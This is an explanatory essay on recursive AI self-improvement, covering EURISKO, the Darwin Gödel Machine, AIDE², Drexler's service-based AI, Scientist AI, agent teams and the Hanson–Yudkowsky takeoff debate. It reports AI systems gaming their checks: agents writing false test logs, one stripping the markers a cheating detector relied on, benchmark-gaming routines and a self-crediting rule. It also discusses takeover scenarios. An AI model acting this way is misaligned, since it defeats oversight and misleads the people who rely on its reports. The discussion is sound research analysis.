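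AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to propose changes to code, and it has cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is a weak loop of self-improvement, because the saving is small and doesn't make the resulting model any better at proposing changes.

### Proofs and rules of thumb

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself. It begins with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and the reward it should maximise. One part of the program searches for a proof that switching to some new code would bring more expected reward than continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, the program makes the switch. If the axioms are right, the program never makes a change that lowers its expected reward.

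Such proofs are not possible for any realistic AI system. For example, giving a coding agent a tool for running tests might help it or confuse it, depending on how its language model responds. Researchers can find out which with an afternoon's experiment, but they can't derive the answer from axioms.

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, written at Stanford around 1980, changed itself without proofs. It stored its rules of thumb as data, each with a numerical rating of its worth, and some of the rules created or changed other rules. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of the space-combat game Traveller. The winning fleet consisted of a large number of slow, heavily armed ships. Lenat and EURISKO won again the next year, after the tournament's rules had changed. Lenat, who had guided the program throughout, gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%.

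One of EURISKO's rules earned a high worth score by finding valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of discoverers. The program's improvements to its own rules eventually tailed off. Lenat decided that EURISKO lacked common sense, and he spent most of the following decades writing down everyday knowledge for another program, Cyc.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that edits itself but replaced the proofs with tests. Their system consists of coding agents, each a language model with fixed weights surrounded by ordinary code (the harness) that gives the model tools and instructions.

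In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The agent reads the logs of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version then tries 10 tasks, and 50 more if it does well enough. Any version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. This was useful, because two ancestors of the best agent had scored below their parents.

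After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of bugs in real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

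Some of the measured gain came from selecting agents on the same tasks used to score them. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, over seven points more than on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench gain was also measured on tasks used in the search.

The improvements carried over to other models and tasks, though unevenly. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19% of a SWE-bench sample and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the original agent's score, but the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20%.

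The agents also cheated. Some produced false logs of tests they had never run. When the team started a separate run to reduce this behaviour, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the team's detector relied on. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, now lists shortcuts around constraints and changes that pass benchmarks but fail in use among the main engineering problems of self-improvement.

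### AIDE²

In July 2026, Weco AI announced AIDE², which applies the same idea to agents that do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a piece of code, such as a program that trains a small model, until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's harness. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new research agent beats the best previous one on data that the research agent never sees.

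In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while Weco's own commercial agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The team then tried the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search:

| Benchmark | Original agent | Final agent | Weco's commercial agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
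| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Machine-learning research code (FML-Bench) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

These results are better evidence than the seven accepted rewrites. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* calculates that if 99 proposals were all exactly as good as the original, the system would still accept 4.2 of them on average, because a lucky test score occasionally beats the record. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites. Many of the real proposals were clearly worse than the original, so luck alone should have produced fewer than 4.2 acceptances, but counts this small are weak evidence. On the benchmarks, the final agent undoubtedly beats the one it started from. It also clearly beats the commercial agent in programming contests and weather forecasting, and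 the other two results are close to ties.

The final agent switches between several strategies when it gets stuck. It also gives its model short summaries instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks and left more money for experiments. The final harness helped other models too. In programming contests, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with it, while Anthropic's far stronger Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original harness on the same budget.

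Srikanth and colleagues measured cheating on a task outside the search, which was to speed up small routines used in training neural networks. They counted a routine as a cheat if it looked fast on its own but crashed, or lost more than half its speed advantage, inside a real training program. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the commercial agent. With only 38 cases, the final agent's lead over the commercial one is about three routines.

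The final agent also fixed a bug in one task's scoring program, which had crashed whenever a test case failed. The fix was legitimate, but an agent that can change its own scoring could also inflate its score.

### Do improved systems become better improvers?

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement by whether a change that the system keeps alters how it makes the next one. EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine both meet this criterion, since each new rule or agent could help write its successors. AIDE² did not meet it in its main run, because Weco's commercial agent, rather than the improved agents, wrote all 99 rewrites.

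It is harder to show that the later improver is better. Suppose an agent gains 10 points in its first month of self-modification and 15 in its second. It may have become better at making improvements, or improvements may have become easier to find. To tell which, researchers can give the early and late improvers identical copies of one system to improve and the same budget, then compare the results.

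Srikanth and colleagues ran this test on AIDE². They took the best agent from the first half of the run and had either that agent or Weco's commercial agent improve it, with three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grade was 0.780 when the evolved agent made the improvements and 0.782 when the commercial one did. The evolved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the team called the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. More runs would have been too expensive.

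Zhang and colleagues compared the Darwin Gödel Machine with a version in which the original agent made every modification, and that version's gains soon tapered off. This is fair evidence that a whole run achieves more when the agent making the modifications can itself change. However, the two versions were soon modifying different agents, so the comparison can't show that a later agent would improve the same starting agent more than the original would.

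The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on the assumption that agents that score better at programming will be better at modifying themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform, because a high-scoring agent can still have poor descendants.

Few other studies have run the proper test. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* examined 26 studies that claim to have produced a better improver and found that only four compared early and late improvers from identical starting points on matched budgets. The later improver did better in three of them. In one of these, MetaRSI, the original improver raised a system's score by 4.9 points and the updated one by 7.2. In the fourth, which tested an older system called STOP, the improver got better at improving programs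 when it used GPT-4 but worse when it used the weaker GPT-3.5.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (September 2026), a survey by Wu, Wen and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but no study has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine change only the harness, not the model's weights, and people chose the tasks, the scoring and the rule for what to keep. Once the harness uses the model well, further changes to it can probably add little. The gain of 7.2 points against 4.9 comes from only one comparison of early and late improvers. To show reliable acceleration, researchers would have to repeat the comparison over many rounds and find the later improver's advantage growing each time.

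The finding doesn't rule out acceleration. Hardly anyone has funded the experiments that would detect it, and the survey covers published systems, while the leading companies also use AI to help develop whole new models.

### Why the scoring test matters so much

The loops described here keep whatever scores well, so they also favor changes that score well only because the scoring is faulty. The simplest fault is random error. If a test has a typical error of 2 points and a system tries 99 changes that make no difference, the highest score will be about 5 points above the original's on average. Retesting the top scorer on fresh tasks corrects for this. In AIDE², about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best previous agent on the scores the agents could see, and only the hidden data showed that they were not real improvements. A stricter rule for accepting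 changes also helps. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* describes one by Sun and colleagues that cut the share of false acceptances from as much as 20.7% to zero in their experiments.

Testing on new tasks helps less when the judge is wrong. If a language model used as a judge gives higher scores to long, confident answers, the loop will produce longer and more confident answers, and the judge will score them highly on new tasks too. In one study, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy against hidden solutions stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task the changes were meant for.

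This is why the method, like reinforcement learning, has worked best in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the results. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes a roadmap by 35 researchers who see coding as the clearest route to recursive self-improvement. They sorted 491 papers into five levels and put only 5.9% at the top, where AI can redesign the improvement process itself. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google supplies AlphaEvolve's models and search, but customers write the evaluator, so they have to find a reliable score themselves.

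No one has an evaluator for HLMI. A loop could use a collection of benchmarks, but the leading models already do better on benchmarks than in ordinary office work. Testing whether a system has become a better AI researcher is also slow. AIDE² could try 99 rewrites in eight days only because its research tasks were small. An agent that improves at such tasks may or may not be better at planning a six-month project, and testing this directly would take six months.

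## General ability from many separate services: Drexler's proposal and systems of agents

In AIDE², one agent rewrote another, and neither rewrote itself. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI as a whole could improve in a similar way. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that machines could come to do everything people do without anyone building a single machine that does it all.

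### Bounded services

Drexler calls the proposal Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service is a task that a system performs for a client with limited time and computation, such as translating a document or planning a delivery route. A coordinating service passes each request to whichever services can handle it. If none can, a development service builds a new one, which makes the collection general. The collection as a whole could amount to HLMI even if no single service did.

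Some services would be agents in the ordinary sense, but Drexler thinks a single agent that has open-ended goals of its own, runs everything and rewrites itself is unnecessary.

A system can need broad knowledge for a narrow task. A translation system, for example, works better with more knowledge of medicine, law and history, but its task ends once it has translated the text. Drexler argues that optimising such a system for quality and speed also leaves it less computation for anything else, such as thinking about world domination.

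Drexler also distinguishes learning from competence. An expert who could no longer form memories would still be an expert, and developers routinely release software that does not change while people use it. A separate training system can collect experience from every copy of the software, so the copies don't need to be able to change their own programs. For example, a thousand cars that each drive for an hour provide a thousand hours of practice.

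### Improvement without a self-improving agent

If AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can take over those of AI researchers, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for network designs and laying out chips. Different teams already do these tasks, and none requires universal competence. A tool that speeds up one of them leads to better AI, which leads to better tools. This is recursive self-improvement of a whole industry, and no single program has to redesign itself. The economist Robin Hanson similarly expects gains to be spread across an economy.

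Drexler also argues that a program that could redesign itself would have to be good at designing AI before it became dangerous in other ways. Its developers could use that skill openly, one task at a time, and would gain little by building it into an agent that redesigns itself. This is a good argument that nobody needs such an agent, but people may build one anyway, and Drexler expects that they will unless somebody actively prevents it. He hopes that powerful security services will exist by then.

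CAIS allows for fast progress. Drexler distinguishes people who participate in research, and so slow it down, from people who set its objectives or monitor it from outside. A new training method has no effect on the world until somebody uses it in a product, so basic research could run at machine speed while people took their time over applications. This separation is imperfect, however, because research agents run code on real computers, often with internet access.

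### Designing a drug

Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, once imagined a superintelligent system told to cure cancer that steals resources and kidnaps people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody would develop biomedical research as one task for one machine. Drexler's general scheme for design work, applied to a drug for a cancer that has stopped responding to treatment, would look roughly like this:

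| Stage | What the services do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Discuss the problem in ordinary language and ask about anything unclear | Which disease to treat, and which side effects are tolerable |
| Specification | Turn the request into measurable targets, such as how tightly the drug must bind to a mutant protein | Whether the targets express what they want |
| Search | One service proposes molecules, and others predict their binding, toxicity and ease of manufacture | Nothing in each round |
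| Criticism | Rival services look for flaws in the best candidates | Which candidates deserve money |
| Experiments | Plan laboratory work, run robots and analyse results | Whether to allow animal tests |
| Clinical trials | Design the trials and watch for harm | Regulators, ethics committees, doctors and patients all have a say |
| Upgrades | Store the results and use them to improve the predictors | Whether to release the new versions |

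No service in the table has the goal of curing cancer. The service that proposes molecules only has to find ones that score well, which is also a weakness, because a molecule might score well only because the toxicity predictor misses some kinds of harm. AlphaEvolve's programs exploited lenient evaluators in a similar way. Drexler relies on the rival services and the laboratory to catch such errors. Even if the search were fast, the clinical trials would still take years.

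### Will people choose agents?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had proposed a similar idea called "tool AI". His model was Google Maps, which calculates the best route and shows it to the driver, whereas an agent would also drive. The writer Gwern criticized this idea before Drexler's report appeared, arguing in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools because they are more useful and will be more intelligent.

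People want a system to complete a task rather than advise them on how to do it. Requiring a person to approve every step also limits how fast the process can run. If people account for a share *h* of the time a job takes, speeding up everything else can make it at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, a trading program that spends half its time waiting for approval can become at most twice as fast. Human involvement may not improve the result either. In chess, teams of a person and a program were once strong, but by about 2007 their losses increasingly came from the person's mistakes.

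Gwern argues that a system learns better if it can choose what data to examine, how long to think and when to use a tool. Gwern also argues that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act. This second argument assumes the agent has learned when acting doesn't help, and it leaves out the harm mistakes can do. Gwern also uses "action" very broadly, to include a network's choice of which part of an image to process. A service in Drexler's sense can make that choice without having any goal beyond its task.

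The market has mostly developed as Gwern predicted, and the leading companies now sell agents that write and run code. But these agents are usually compatible with CAIS, because a person gives them a task that might take hours and they stop when it is finished. Much of their ability also comes from pretraining, which involves no actions.

Drexler concedes that people will hand over decisions that depend on speed, such as those in missile defence. For slower and more important decisions, he argues, a system that could choose well could also suggest several good options, and a leader would lose little by taking an hour to pick one. This argument is convincing for a government planning its defence policy for the next ten years, but less so for a company whose competitors let machines make hundreds of moderately important decisions a day.

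### Would one learner do better?

Richard Ngo discussed the proposal with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo thought it plausible that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman system existed, but doubted that the services would stay competitive once one did.

One reason is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing about Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it constantly and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. It is hard to see how a service that understood the ideas could pass all of this to another that wrote the sentences. Ngo allows that an intelligent system could have parts, but objects to parts whose roles people have to specify or understand, because networks trained end to end were already beating such designs.

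The other reason is that people use the same mental abilities for nearly everything. If legal and medical services both require reasoning, reading and memory, it is cheaper to build those abilities once. If the combined system can also pick up new tasks quickly, as people do, there is little need to develop a separate service for each one.

Drexler answers part of this by pointing out that services can share components and that a system with broad knowledge can still have a narrow job. He also suggests representing tasks and services as points in the same mathematical space, so that a coordinator could send each task to the nearest service. This would help find the right specialist, but it would do little for a task like Ngo's essay, where the difficulty is making all the parts fit together.

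### A system that behaves as an agent anyway

Ngo also sees the most danger in the coordinator. To combine services for an unfamiliar project, it would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans. If its training rewarded the final result, it might use every other service to pursue that result. A company could build such a coordinator gradually. Once its chief executive can't improve on one system's strategy or another's execution, the owners might remove the chief executive, connect the two systems and tell them to maximise shareholder value.

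Drexler's main defence is to split the coordinator's job again and to choose what its advice is optimised for. Suppose a plan would earn $100 million if the client adopted it. The client adopts it half the time if it is described honestly and nine times out of ten if its merits are exaggerated. If an adviser is trained to maximise actual earnings, honesty scores $50 million on average and exaggeration scores $90 million. If its training instead scores what the plan would earn *once adopted*, both descriptions score $100 million, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating.

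This removes one incentive to manipulate people. But Drexler admits that clients may still buy whichever adviser sounds best, and developers would then unintentionally select for persuasiveness. He also accepts that no sharp line separates a group of services from an agent, and that services could develop agent-like behaviour together. He considers people who deliberately build systems to maximise money an especially difficult problem. Ngo and Drexler agree that a company run by machines for unlimited profit would be dangerous. They disagree more about whether a carefully divided system could compete with it.

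### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a powerful system, called Scientist AI, around the safest kind of service, answering questions. One part of the system produces theories that explain the data, and another uses those theories to give the probability that a statement is true. Scientist AI could suggest hypotheses and experiments to researchers, check the actions of agents, or help people develop stronger AI more safely.

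A prediction can influence events, for instance if an election forecast persuades people not to vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking an AI system about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the design in more detail. They would label most training text as something a person claimed, so that the system treats "I must avoid being shut down" as evidence about the writer and not as an aim to copy. Training would never reward an answer for its consequences. Before the system released an answer or allowed an action, it would compare two probabilities of harm, *p* if it goes ahead and *q* if it does not, and refuse if

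ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) > α

If going ahead would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the difference is about 2.3, so a system with α set at 2 would refuse. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch, the kind of action such a predictor would check first.

The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To do serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. Such predictors should be rare among those that training could produce, and nothing in the training favours them. The proof depends heavily on that rarity, and the paper specifies what the labelling must achieve but gives no finished method for it. The proof also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or any agent built on top of the predictor. The essay *Some Thoughts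 on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the system would have the same alignment failures as agents.

Scientist AI is an incomplete route to HLMI because most work requires taking action. Bengio and colleagues would have separate code take the actions and use the predictor to check them. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, is already researching such extensions, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Gwern's economic argument also applies here, because a low α blocks useful actions along with harmful ones, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to raise it.

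### Patchworks and societies

Drexler expected people to assemble services deliberately. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that general intelligence emerges from a network of agents that nobody designed as a whole. They call this "patchwork AGI". In their example, one agent finds news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a coordinator writes the report. A single agent can now do all four jobs.

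Their economic argument has held up better. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper ones where they can, which creates demand for specialized systems and for software that chooses between them. Shared standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol make it easier to connect agents to tools and data. People could also be part of the patchwork, for instance by doing physical work for agents that set the objectives.

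A patchwork could appear gradually or suddenly. If thousands of capable agents and tools already existed, a better coordinator might very quickly raise what they could do together. This resembles a hardware overhang, with unused skills in place of unused chips. The effect of memory systems on ARC-AGI-3 scores is some evidence that the systems around a model can matter this much. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, though the change may be too gradual to say when it happened.

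Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further, calling the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that language, writing and bureaucracy each made people collectively more intelligent without improving individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not need to understand the economy they made possible. They expect the next step to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, which can copy themselves, divide up a problem and recombine the results.

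They also report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often produce something like an argument between several people in their written reasoning. In experiments, strengthening this pattern improved accuracy on hard problems. Nobody deliberately trained the models to reason this way, but reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers made the pattern more common.

The finding supports the claim that disagreement helps reasoning, but it counts against the need for separate minds, since one network supplied all the voices. The historical argument is suggestive at best, because no earlier mind could be copied or enlarged. Evans and colleagues also use "intelligence explosion" in a different sense, to mean the appearance of a new social form of intelligence, which need not involve AI improving AI. A social route would not have to be slow, since agents can exchange messages far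 faster than the members of a human institution.

### What developers built

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2. At the time, separate networks recognised faces, translated and played Go, and Drexler expected broad ability to come from joining many such specialists. Instead, as Ngo correctly argued, it came from single models. One language model now translates, writes programs, reads images and proves theorems, largely because these skills share the same training.

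Specialised systems are still in use. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any chatbot does, and language models use calculators, search engines and proof checkers. Many large models also divide work among their own parts. In a "mixture of experts", a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Drexler cited this approach as evidence for specialisation, but developers train the router and the experts together, and the experts' specialities seldom resemble human jobs.

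Drexler's picture of AI development is closer to what happened. Companies automate research one task at a time, and their released models do not rewrite themselves. But the industry is less distributed than the proposal suggests. A few laboratories build the strongest general models, and each uses its own models to help develop the next.

### Do teams beat single agents?

Companies often give difficult tasks to teams of agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reported that a lead agent with several assistants scored 90% higher than a single agent on the company's own test of research questions. But such teams used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained most of the variation in performance on a related benchmark, so a fair comparison has to give the team and the single agent the same amount of computation.

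*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 configurations, using the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams also tended to help less, or to do harm, once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

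Tran and Kiela found much the same for questions that require several linked facts, in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking Token Budgets* (2026). With equal budgets, one agent usually matched or beat a team. They argue that this is because a message between agents can lose information but cannot add any that the sender did not have. A team can still do better if a single agent would lose track of a very long text, or if the team has more computation to spend. Both studies used models much weaker than those of December 2026, so the 45% threshold may no longer hold, but messages between agents can still lose information.

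OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is the most impressive example so far of AI agents working together. The company began on 1 September 2026, after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours (Metz, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*). They tried different approaches, exchanged partial results and used OpenAI's programming system Codex to combine the promising ones. They sent 2.7 million messages in all (MENA Startup Digest, *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours*).

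That comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent at the same speed. Each agent sent a message roughly every twenty minutes. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", which is a few dollars per agent-hour.

Mathematics suits such a team because a checker can pick out an attempt that works. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of finding a key step, 300 agents would have a 95% chance that at least one found it. Agents that run on the same model often miss the same steps, so adding more helps less than it would if they were independent.

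The run partly fits Drexler's proposal because the task was bounded and OpenAI's mathematicians chose and directed it, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes. But the agents all ran on one unreleased general model, rather than being separate specialists built by different developers. OpenAI called the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

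It is also uncertain how much of the method came from the agents. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing about unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even without that dispute, the result could not show how much the teamwork contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the same model the same problem and budget, but with 100 agents or one, and let it run for longer.

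## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate over a sudden intelligence explosion

Any of these routes could lead to machines that are good at designing machines. Some people think progress would then accelerate so much that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded MIRI, argued about this at length in 2008, and people have repeated their arguments in many later disputes about takeoff.

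### Good's argument

The idea is older than the debate. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", according to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). With one step spelled out, it runs:

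1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. If people designed the first one, it could therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. Each new machine could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

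Steps 1 to 4 are coherent, but they don't guarantee step 5. The first machine can improve on its own design because it is more able than its designers were. The second machine had a much better designer, so it may not be able to improve on its own design.

The philosopher David Chalmers made this gap explicit. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument in three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
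2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse.

Each premise assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or ban gets in the way. The second also requires a method that people can extend. Developers can usually improve a learning algorithm, but copying a brain more accurately does not produce a more intelligent one.

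The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligence. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument. The thesis would fail if, for example, a 10% gain in intelligence led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines would then keep improving forever, but they would never be more than about 21% more intelligent than the one that started the process. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this thesis.

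The argument does not require a single quantity called intelligence. It could use programming ability instead, if better programmers can write programs that program even better than they do. But the explosion would then extend only to abilities that improve along with programming. Chalmers also takes "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone could accept all three premises and still expect a slow takeoff.

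### Yudkowsky's case for a single project

Hanson and Yudkowsky held the debate in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, and MIRI published it as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both men thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century. They disagreed most about how likely a single AI was to go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

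Yudkowsky called a sudden intelligence explosion "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later post that scores both men's predictions, quotes him defining foom as a rise in intelligence that takes weeks or hours and happens in one place. During the debate, he added that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument.

Yudkowsky had in mind a seed AI, which starts with modest general ability and uses it to improve its own design. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he had pointed out that evolution built most of the brain before there was any general intelligence to help. AI designers could instead begin with a crude but complete mind and let it help build the rest.

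Yudkowsky argued first from human evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, and its overall anatomy is much like a chimpanzee's. Evolution also did not need exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence. Yudkowsky inferred that minds don't get drastically harder to improve on the way to the human level, and that a few late changes to an AI might make an enormous difference.

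Hanson thought the crucial change was that humans could pass on knowledge that had previously died with its owner. On this view, a clever brain gains little alone, and humans get their power from sharing what they learn across a population. Even if Yudkowsky was right about the past, his argument gives little information about how hard it is to improve a mind already at the human level.

Yudkowsky relied most on recursion. People have added to human knowledge for thousands of years with brains that have hardly changed, whereas a seed AI would improve the intelligence it uses to make further improvements. He compared this to reinvesting interest. A $100 bond at 10% pays $500 in interest over fifty years if the owner spends the interest each year, but reinvesting it turns the $100 into about $11,700.

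Yudkowsky acknowledged that many such loops die out. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up once but then has no further improvements to make. EURISKO also ran out of useful changes to its own rules. He compared self-improvement to a pile of uranium in which each splitting atom causes, on average, *k* others to split. If *k* is 0.9, one split leads to about ten in total, but if *k* is 1.1, the hundredth generation alone has nearly 14,000. He concluded that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode, because returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate for it to improve at a speed people could follow.

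Yudkowsky's remaining argument was that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, which a few deep insights would supply. A single insight such as calculus makes a whole class of problems easy. A small team that found the right insights might build what he called "a brain in a box in a basement". If the AI needed more hardware, it could take over poorly defended computers on the internet.

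### Hanson's case for a shared acceleration

Hanson also expected a drastic acceleration, but of the whole economy. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divided human history into eras of roughly steady growth:

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
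| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |
| The next era, if the pattern continues | a week to a month | 60- to 250-fold |

The forecast in the last row is a little faster than its assumptions imply. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. Either would still be astonishing. Hanson thought machines that could do most human mental work might bring about growth that fast, because human labour is the economy's main scarce input. He expected brain emulations to be the first such machines.

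Hanson believed the gains had spread more evenly with each transition. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely, farmers displaced hunters less completely, and industrial countries traded with others and could not stop them from copying. He credited this trend mainly to better ways of sharing information, and expected the next transition to be more like industry than like the arrival of humans.

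This is weak evidence, as Hanson partly conceded. There are only two measured speed-ups, and the earliest doubling time rests on rough guesses about population. Yudkowsky also objected that the trend depends on human brains throughout. If chip engineers ran on the chips they designed, and so thought twice as fast with each new generation, it would be very odd if chips kept improving at the old rate.

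Hanson next argued from a thought experiment in which a company, UberTool, uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results secret, and plans to emerge when it can dominate most industries. Few investors would believe the plan. The nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and even with these tools it was never radically more productive than other teams. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

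Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance and becomes 50% better, the team improves by only 2.5%. A better text editor doesn't improve the brain that thinks of the sentences. This argument explains Engelbart's failure well, but it also supports Hanson's side. An AI project that gets 99% of its ideas, chips and software from the rest of the world has the same problem as Engelbart, and can't pull far ahead until its AI produces most of these itself.

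They also disagreed about method. Hanson trusted concepts that economists had tested on many cases. He pointed out that ordinary growth already involves dozens of factors, some of which speed up each other's growth in several loops. Growth is still usually steady and exponential, because other effects, such as diminishing returns, limit these loops. Yudkowsky thought none of those cases included a mind that redesigns itself, so a rough causal argument was the best anybody could do. Both objections are fair, which is one reason the debate ended without agreement.

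### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the dispute into a single formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whether from its developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

Suppose the system does most of the work, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance is constant, then

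dI/dt = cI, which gives I = I₀e^(ct)

where I₀ is the starting level and *c* a constant. This is exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance instead falls in proportion as intelligence rises, one more factor of *I* appears:

dI/dt = cI², which gives I = I₀ / (1 − cI₀t)

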